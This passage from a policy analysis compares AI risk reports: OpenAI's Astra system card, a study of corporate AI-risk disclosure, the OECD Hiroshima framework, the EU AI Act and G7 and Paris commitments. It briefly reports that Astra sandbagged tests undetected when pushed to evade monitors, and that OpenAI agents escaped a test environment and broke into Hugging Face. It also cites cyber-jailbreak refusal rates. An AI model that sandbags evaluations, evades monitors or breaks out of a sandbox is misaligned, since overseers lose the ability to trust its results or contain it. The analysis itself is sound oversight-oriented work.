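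OpenAI's own safety framework defines Critical in almost the same way as its EU document defines tier 3, so Astra appears to have reached tier 3. If it has, OpenAI needs to add a fourth tier, because the EU chapter requires at least one tier above any that the developer's models have reached. This is one of the few points on which an outsider can use the public documents to check whether a signatory needs to change its Framework.

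The cyber results still don't measure how much risk the released product carries. OpenAI measured Astra's published benchmark scores under a special form of access for defensive security work, and ordinary users get a more restricted version. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. If an attacker had an independent 8.5% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 59%. Other safeguards in the product should lower that chance, but a skilled attacker who learns from each failure might raise it.

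OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes one set of tests in which attackers can try repeatedly, and the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help every time. Other developers could copy this demanding measure. OpenAI also warns that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones, because the tests, graders and policies behind them have changed. If OpenAI can't always use its published scores to compare its own models over time, outsiders will have even more trouble using them to compare OpenAI's models with another company's.

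The system card also reports that Astra could deliberately do badly in tests without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. The conditions were artificial, and the result doesn't show that Astra hid any ability in the cyber tests. Still, it means that a low score from a very capable model needs more supporting evidence than one from a weak model.

The Model Report on Astra has to supply much of what the public documents leave out. Officials can use its results, methods and sample outputs to check how many attempts the model had, how the default product differs from the special version, and whether the margin is more than a general statement of caution.

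The best way for the public to compare developers is through a shared benchmark. noze's table includes results on ExploitGym, another test of the ability to exploit flaws. Astra scored 42.4%, Sol scored 30.3%, and two Anthropic models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, scored 30.4% and 22.0%. If the models had similar tools and numbers of attempts, this is decent evidence that Astra is the best at this kind of hacking. It is much weaker evidence that Astra carries the most risk, since a strong model with tight access controls can be safer than a weaker one that anybody can misuse.

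### What large companies say about their risks

A recent study shows that outsiders can learn little from most other companies. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri and colleagues examined the public documents of 200 large listed companies. The sample was the 100 largest in the world by market value in December 2025 and another 100 chosen at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000.

The researchers searched the companies' websites in early 2026 and narrowed nearly 14,000 results to 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model then classified passages by whether the company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and people checked the results. A single statement that a risk existed counted as an acknowledgement. The researchers emailed 173 companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, but only 16 replied.

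Even by this generous standard, 32 of the 100 largest companies did not acknowledge any AI risk. For the largest 1,000, the researchers estimate the share at 62%, with a margin of about eight points either way. The most common risks in the top 100 were:

| Risk | Companies that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% |
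| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% |

Saeri and colleagues compared how often companies acknowledged each risk with how severe 272 experts judged it to be, and found no clear relationship. Only four of the top 100 companies mentioned dangerous capabilities, such as deception or a model's ability to copy itself. None mentioned developers racing to release AI at the expense of safety.

The top 100 included 13 developers of general-purpose AI, such as Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. Eleven acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that acts against human goals or values. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because their shares are not publicly traded. The study therefore provides little evidence about the companies that publish the most on severe risks, and it can't show whether the EU Code has changed what they disclose. It also measures only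 what companies write about risks, which may differ from how they manage them.

Saeri and colleagues consider version 2.0 of the reporting framework an improvement, partly because the OECD now asks about systemic risks and gives indicative thresholds. The OECD also invites organisations to describe uses of their systems that could pose an intolerable risk. But it does not ask which risks an organisation faces or which risk each safeguard is meant to address, so an organisation could describe its whole process for managing risk without naming any of its own risks.

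In the study, 71 of the top 100 companies reported some kind of safeguard, but they rarely tied it to a particular risk. This matters because a safeguard that works well against one danger can be useless against another. Encrypting a model's weights, for example, makes them harder to steal but does not stop a paying customer from using the model to plan a cyberattack. A reader could therefore count the safeguards without knowing whether any of them addressed the main danger.

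The researchers propose a common core of risks for all large companies to report on, with additional risks that depend on a company's industry and its role in developing or using AI. This would satisfy the first of the seven conditions without requiring companies to report on irrelevant risks, such as nerve agents for a railway operator. They also argue that confidential reports to regulators should supplement public disclosure rather than replace it, because investors and researchers can compare companies only if there is a public record. The EU Code does not meet that standard, even where its Model Reports are thorough.

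Climate reporting is the model for this approach. It began with inconsistent voluntary statements and led to common standards and then legal duties. Saeri and colleagues cite research that found British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors once they had to report them. The precedent is encouraging, but emissions are easier to compare because every company can measure them in tonnes of carbon dioxide. There is no equivalent unit for the risk that a model will help someone attack a power grid.

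### Comparing governance instead of risk

Defenders of the reporting framework can reply that these objections miss its purpose. The OECD reports are meant to show how organisations govern AI, not to measure the danger of each model. Bogen and colleagues describe the aim as a "bird's-eye view" of an institution's behaviour. A report can show how a company chooses which risks to study, who can stop a release and how the company uses outside advice, none of which would appear in a table of test scores.

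This is a valid defence against the criticism that the reports don't rank models by risk. The stated aim was to make "risk mitigation measures" comparable, which is more modest than making the risks themselves comparable, but still worthwhile. A business choosing between two suppliers may want to know whether each has an incident procedure, and it doesn't need a cyber risk score to find out.

Readers can also use governance statements to check whether a company's account of its actions matches its stated rules. In its 2025 report, OpenAI wrote that a model with a Critical rating needs sufficient safeguards before the company can develop it further. In September 2026, when it gave Astra that rating, OpenAI said it had delayed parts of the model's development while it strengthened its protections. Outsiders can't verify how complete the delay was, but they can see that OpenAI's account is broadly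 consistent with its published rule.

The defence is weaker when readers want to know whose governance is better. In the same 2025 report, OpenAI wrote that it runs certain tests in environments that "meet high security standards", with access only for authorised users, logging and monitoring. Fifteen months later, its agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI may have described its practices accurately, but its list covers who could get into the environment and how the company monitored it, and does not mention limits on what a model inside could reach. A simple comparison would have grouped OpenAI with a company whose test environment had no internet connection.

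Comparing mitigation measures therefore requires some of the same information as comparing risks. Readers need to know which danger a measure addresses, which systems it covers and whether anyone has tested it. The OECD could request these details without asking companies to publish risk scores or confidential information. Until it does, readers can use the reports to make a fair comparison of which practices companies claim to have, but a much poorer one of how well those practices work.

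## Do governments recognise one framework under the other, or plan a common method?

No government appears to accept an OECD report in place of anything the AI Act requires. The EU and Japan covered AI governance in joint statements in 2024, 2025 and 2026, but none provides for recognition. In May 2026 the G7 promised talks on comparable risk assessments, but it had apparently not published a common method by the end of November.

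### What an OECD report is worth under EU law

The OECD tells reporting organisations that taking part does not amount to compliance or equivalence with another framework. Compliance would mean that a company's report shows it has met, for example, its duties under the AI Act. Equivalence would mean that the two frameworks have the same requirements, so a company that satisfies one also satisfies the other. The OECD notes that frameworks may differ in scope and expectations.

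However, the OECD cannot decide what the Commission accepts. That depends on EU law, and Article 55 of the AI Act gives providers of systemic-risk models three ways to show compliance:

- follow a code of practice under Article 56, until a harmonised standard is available;
- comply with a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request;
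- use "alternative adequate means", which the Commission assesses.

The Hiroshima Code does not qualify as a code of practice under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which concerns codes at EU level, and the OECD questionnaire is not a harmonised standard. Article 56 mentions international approaches, but a provider cannot rely on that phrase to demonstrate compliance.

The third route is for developers outside the EU Code. Nothing in the Act stops such a developer from sending its OECD report to the AI Office as evidence. Suppose it has to show that it tested a new model for cyber risk. The report might explain that the company tests all its major models, hires outside red-teamers and has a committee that can stop a release. Officials would learn who makes the decisions, but they would still need the test tasks, the scores and the reasons for releasing this model. The report would also lack confidential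 information, which is often what a regulator most needs.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models suggest that non-signatories carry out a gap analysis, comparing their own measures with those in a code that the Commission has found adequate. A developer that refused to sign the EU Code might therefore still have to explain how its measures compare with the code's. It could use its OECD report for some of the material on governance.

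Using the report this way also carries a legal risk, because the Commission can fine a company that sends it misleading text in reply to a formal request.

So far this is mostly hypothetical, since the well-known model developers that reported to the OECD in 2026 have all signed the EU Code. Signatories of the Safety and Security chapter must give the AI Office a Framework and Model Reports, and cannot submit an OECD report instead. The OECD also requires companies to answer all its questions, even if they have already answered similar ones for the AI Office. Companies can save work by copying non-confidential text from one document to the other, and they do not need any government's agreement to do so.

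### The EU–Japan statements

The EU and Japan would be good candidates to recognise each other's AI frameworks. Japan started the Hiroshima Process, the EU supports it, and Japanese ministers and EU commissioners meet regularly in a Digital Partnership Council.

The EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council's *Joint Statement of the second meeting* (2024) contains the most ambitious wording on AI. On 30 April 2024, before the EU Code existed, the two sides said they would continue to foster "interoperability" between AI governance frameworks on the basis of the Hiroshima Process. As a first step, they would share information about their frameworks, including the Commission's voluntary AI Pact and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. They would also encourage organisations to commit to the Hiroshima Code.

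A year later, the EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council's *Joint Statement of the third meeting* (2025) no longer mentioned interoperability between AI frameworks. The two sides wanted to advance the results of the Hiroshima Process, promote it beyond the G7 and work towards an administrative arrangement on AI.

The EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council's *Joint Statement of the fourth meeting* (2026), of 5 May, has a separate item on regulatory cooperation, which notes that the EU's AI Act is taking effect in phases and that Japan now has its own AI Act. The two sides acknowledge that it is important to cooperate more closely "to enhance mutual understanding of governance frameworks". They also reaffirm their commitment to signing an arrangement on AI research and safety, but the wording leaves it unclear whether they had already signed it.

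Mutual understanding means that officials know how the other side's rules work. It may help them avoid needless conflicts, but it does not release companies from any duty. Under mutual recognition, each government accepts the result of the other's procedure. A Japanese camera maker whose product had passed a Japanese security check could sell it in the EU without going through the equivalent European check. For AI, mutual recognition would let a developer meet an EU duty by showing the AI Office an assessment of the same matter made under a Japanese scheme.

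The 2026 statement mentions recognition several times, but on other subjects:

- **Connected devices:** the two sides committed to cooperation on "potential mutual recognition" of cybersecurity schemes. They are trying to align Japan's JC-STAR label with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.
- **Electronic signatures:** they have made contact about how to verify each other's accredited providers, for "possible mutual recognition" in the future.
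- **Academic records:** a pilot project with prototype digital wallets persuaded them that mutual recognition of digital credentials is technically feasible.
- **Personal data:** the EU already has an adequacy decision on Japan, which means it accepts that Japanese law protects personal data well enough for companies to transfer data there. Talks on extending this decision to universities and research have finished.

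Only the last of these is recognition that already exists. It is mutual, since Japan and the Commission adopted equivalent decisions covering each other on the same day in January 2019. The others are described only as "potential" or "possible". Over the three statements, the work on connected devices has moved steadily towards recognition, while the work on AI has not.

| Statement | Connected devices | AI governance |
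|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Promote compatibility of the two frameworks | Foster interoperability, starting with an exchange of information |
| May 2025 | Experts cooperate on standards | Advance the results of the Hiroshima Process |
| May 2026 | Work on potential mutual recognition | Enhance mutual understanding |

The wording on AI may have changed because of the AI Act rather than because relations got worse. In April 2024 neither side had an AI law in force, so they could easily promise interoperability between voluntary schemes. By 2026 the same promise could have implied something about how the Commission would enforce the Act.

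Recognition is also easier for connected devices. A security scheme for cameras sets requirements that a product either meets or does not, which gives the other government a result to accept. The Hiroshima Code has no pass mark, and the OECD does not certify anyone. Japan's AI Act, as parliament passed it in 2025, mainly promotes AI and contains no fines for developers. Japan would have to create an assessment of systemic risk before the Commission could recognise one.

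The EU still promotes the Hiroshima Process abroad. In the 2026 statement, the two sides agreed to encourage more governments and companies, including in the Global South, to support its principles. The EU seems to see the process as a good starting point for countries without AI laws, not as an alternative to its own.

### The dispute over one report for many regimes

Companies that operate in many countries would like to describe their risk management only once. Salesforce, an American software company, has reported to the OECD twice and contributed to version 2.0 of the questionnaire. In *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, its chief ethical and humane use officer, Goldman (2026), calls regulatory fragmentation "the real threat". She argues that countries' different definitions of risk and transparency make it harder for companies to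 comply, and that a common framework and language are now critical, especially as businesses adopt AI agents.

She is right that the definitions differ. The companies, for example, use "critical" in conflicting ways for cyber risk. But common definitions would not be enough for one report to serve every regime. Two regulators could define a serious incident identically and still each insist on receiving the report, because each has to decide whether to act.

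According to Bogen and colleagues, the designers of the OECD framework intended it to prevent duplicated work for global organisations. They tried to make it consistent with other international mechanisms and encouraged alignment with several risk management systems. Concerns about cost and duplication remained after the first round, and the researchers recommended studying more closely how the framework fits with existing ones.

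Bogen and colleagues warn that public reporting alone "is unlikely to suffice" to make companies manage risk thoroughly, and they do not suggest that it could replace regulation. They also distinguish a company's internal documentation from what it publishes, which is usually less detailed. One question they propose for future reports is whether a company documents measures beyond the legal minimum. Including it would make the OECD report a supplement to the law, useful even to readers who already have access to a company's regulatory filings.

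The opposite concern is that a light, voluntary report could substitute for a binding assessment. Among critics of the Hiroshima Process, CAIDP comes closest to this position, since it called for enforceable law in 2025. But it objected to the Hiroshima Code's legal status, not to a plan for recognition. No government appears to have proposed such a plan, which probably explains why so few people have publicly opposed one.

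If someone did propose accepting a Hiroshima report in place of a Model Report, there would be a strong objection. A developer could replace its test results and sample outputs with a general description that the OECD would not verify, and the companies with the most worrying results would benefit the most. It would also save little, because only about six developers currently use both frameworks, and most of them are large companies that can afford to write two documents.

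The objection is much weaker for questions about governance. Both frameworks cover who is responsible for risk and how a company handles incidents. The OECD and the AI Office could agree on one set of governance questions, and companies could give the same answers to both. The AI Office would still receive the full Model Report and could ask for more. OpenAI already uses a single framework document for the AI Act and a Californian law, so companies can avoid some duplication without formal recognition between governments.

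The US government has instead argued for less regulation. In April 2025, the US Mission to the EU urged the Commission not to adopt the draft EU Code in its existing form, according to press reports. Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026) reports that innovation ministers from the G20 group of major economies, meeting in North Carolina in September 2026, called on countries to avoid rules that would hinder technological innovation. The G20 text contains little about the EU Code in particular. The EU and three of its member states belong to the G20, and they could endorse the principle while maintaining that the AI Act does not hinder innovation.

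### The G7 talks in May and October 2026

Governments could make risk assessments more comparable without recognising each other's rules. Each would still require its own assessment, but the assessments would use similar terms, tests or formats.

The G7 (2026) digital ministers took up this idea in Paris on 29 May. They promised discussions on "improving mutual understanding and comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks" with the participation of the OECD and members of an international network of government testing bodies. They also called the revised OECD reporting framework a key platform for making approaches to risk assessment and reporting more coherent. Their declaration does not mention the EU Code.

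*Protection des mineurs, IA et impact énergétique* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP published on Boursorama, described the declaration as relatively cautious. The main disagreement with the United States was over AI's energy use.

The ministers met again online on 20 October, with France in the chair. They agreed to consider introducing common methods for assessing AI risks, according to Jiji Press. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), which summarises the chair's statement from the Japanese government's provisional translation, makes the result sound less definite. According to this summary, G7 members need a coordinated and convergent approach to understanding and identifying risks and incidents and to sharing information about them. That could lead to a common assessment method, but it does not commit members to one.

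The ministers issued the May text as a joint declaration. A chair's statement commits the other participants to less, because it is the chair's account of a meeting.

春夏冬 explains that the statement divides the risks of frontier models into two groups. The first comes from the models themselves and includes cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The second comes from people who misuse models for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. These groups closely match three of the four risks that the EU Code requires signatories to assess. Neither group includes the fourth, harmful manipulation, or the discrimination and privacy risks listed in the Hiroshima Code. A G7 method based on these groups would therefore be narrower than both codes. It might also be easier to agree on, because governments disagree less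 about chemical weapons than about disinformation.

The ministers discussed what developers could do to assess and reduce these risks at every stage, including before release. For further work, the statement suggests using the OECD reporting framework, the testing network, an OECD working party on AI governance and several standards bodies. Developers and independent experts would contribute voluntarily.

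春夏冬 points out that this approach suits Japan, which can bring in a framework it already helps to run. If the G7 created a new organisation, members would have to negotiate its design and leadership from the beginning. In September, L'Écho de Laval ran a headline, *Le G7 travaille à mettre en place un organisme*, about the G7 working to set up a body responsible for AI safety. But the October statement includes only the option of a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the G7's existing work.

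There is a practical case for such a group. The G7 currently deals with the subject through four channels: a digital working group; a group of national cybersecurity agencies; a group of cyber experts from finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors; and a foreign policy cyber group. If AI agents attacked a bank, all four might have a reason to meet, and none would clearly be in charge. But a coordinating group would mainly speed up the exchange of information. It would make companies' risk assessments easier to compare only if it also agreed on definitions and tests.

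### Agreeing on what to count

The G7 ministers want to share information about AI incidents quickly, according to Jiji Press, but governments first have to agree on what counts as an incident.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and applied them to ten cases. They classified five cases for escalation and two for an alert, and discarded the other three, including an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, which had not led to any harm. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but less well for harm that builds up slowly across many users.

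The researchers trace much of this trouble to missing definitions and data. For example, they cite OpenAI's report that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania. They also cite Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models, which found severe "disempowerment potential", roughly a risk of undermining people's own judgement, in fewer than one in 1,000.

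These similar-looking rates measure different problems, one as a share of users and the other as a share of conversations. If each user had 20 conversations a week, and each affected user had one that showed signs of a problem, a rate of 0.07% of users would be only 0.0035% of conversations. A government that compared the two published figures directly could misjudge which product was causing more harm.

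Gomez and colleagues propose that developers first agree on standard categories of harm. International rules on operational risk set a precedent by requiring banks to report losses under shared categories, which made it possible to monitor those losses against set limits. The G7 could ask for the same in AI without deciding how much harm is acceptable. This modest first step would improve the OECD reports and any system for sharing incidents.

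### Joint testing by government institutes

The G7 wants to involve the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, previously called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members, which include the EU, Japan and the United States, have run several joint tests in which institutes from different countries examine the same model and compare results.

The first exercise, in November 2024, used Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta had made available for download. The institutes tested its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent answers. They found that small differences in method and in how each institute ran the model could change the results. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents.

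This work addresses one of the hardest conditions for comparing risk assessments, that the tests involve similar effort. If institutes in London, Tokyo and Brussels can get the same result from the same model, a difference between two models' results is more likely to reflect the models themselves. The institutes could then each test different models and combine the results, which would take fewer resources than having every institute test every model.

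However, the exercises have mostly aimed to improve methods, and they do not rank developers or replace the assessments the AI Act requires. Sharing a model that anyone can download is also easier than sharing an unreleased one, which the developer has good reason to protect. To compare the most capable models before release, several governments would need access to them at the same time, under security arrangements that every developer accepted.

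### Technical standards

A technical standard could achieve much of what mutual recognition would, without the EU recognising the Hiroshima Process. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a provider that complies with a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, often adopt international standards as European ones. If they adopted an international standard on testing models for systemic risk, and the Commission accepted it for the Act, developers could follow the same procedure in Europe and Japan. They could also describe this procedure in their OECD reports, since the Hiroshima Code encourages the use of international standards.

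Europe and Japan are building closer links on digital standards. In 2026, the EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council welcomed work to make Japan's industrial standards committee a "Companion Standardisation Body" of CENELEC, and supported cooperation between two telecommunications standards bodies. These links are not specific to AI. They make it easier to write a common standard for AI risk, but that standard has not yet been written.

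The delay is a serious drawback, since AI models may change several times before a standard is ready. A standard for cyber tests would last longer if it fixed what developers have to report rather than the hacking tasks themselves, which would soon be out of date. It could require developers to state how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and whether its safeguards were on. Developers could then keep changing their tasks, and readers would at least know when two scores were not comparable.

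### The Paris call of November 2026

The most specific promise so far came from a smaller and more mixed group than the G7. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments that signed on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies, including Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society and research organisations also signed.

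They promised to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, based on existing ones. Common standards, tools and methods would support it, with a particular focus on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. These are three of the EU Code's four specified risks, and the fourth is harmful manipulation.

The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and to create a public collection that could include testing protocols, benchmarking tools and risk assessments. This goes further than the G7 texts because it would let the public compare findings. Under the EU Code, the public may receive only a summary of a Model Report, and the OECD questionnaire does not call for test scores. A shared format would also make gaps easier to see, since a blank next to "number of attempts" is more noticeable than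 a detail missing from a long document.

The exception for sensitive findings could remove much of the benefit. Developers may reasonably withhold instructions for an attack, but it is less clear that they should withhold the overall score on a cyber test, and a company might call a poor score sensitive. The commitment doesn't define "sensitive", set a deadline for the common framework or assign anyone to write it.

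Another passage commits the signatories to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities" and to independent evaluation. The word "recognized" allows a regulator to accept a standard from elsewhere but does not require it to.

The list of signatories is the main weakness. Canada and France are the only G7 countries on it, and three EU member states signed but the EU itself did not. Among the large developers, Google, Amazon, Meta and xAI are missing. The list was still open, so this could change. Seven of the ten companies on the list have also signed the whole EU Code, and four of those (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI) published OECD reports in 2026. These four could test a common format by publishing one set of results that fits both frameworks, without waiting for governments.

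Wider agreement will depend partly on the United States, which takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and so will have a large say in whether the talks on comparable risk assessments continue.
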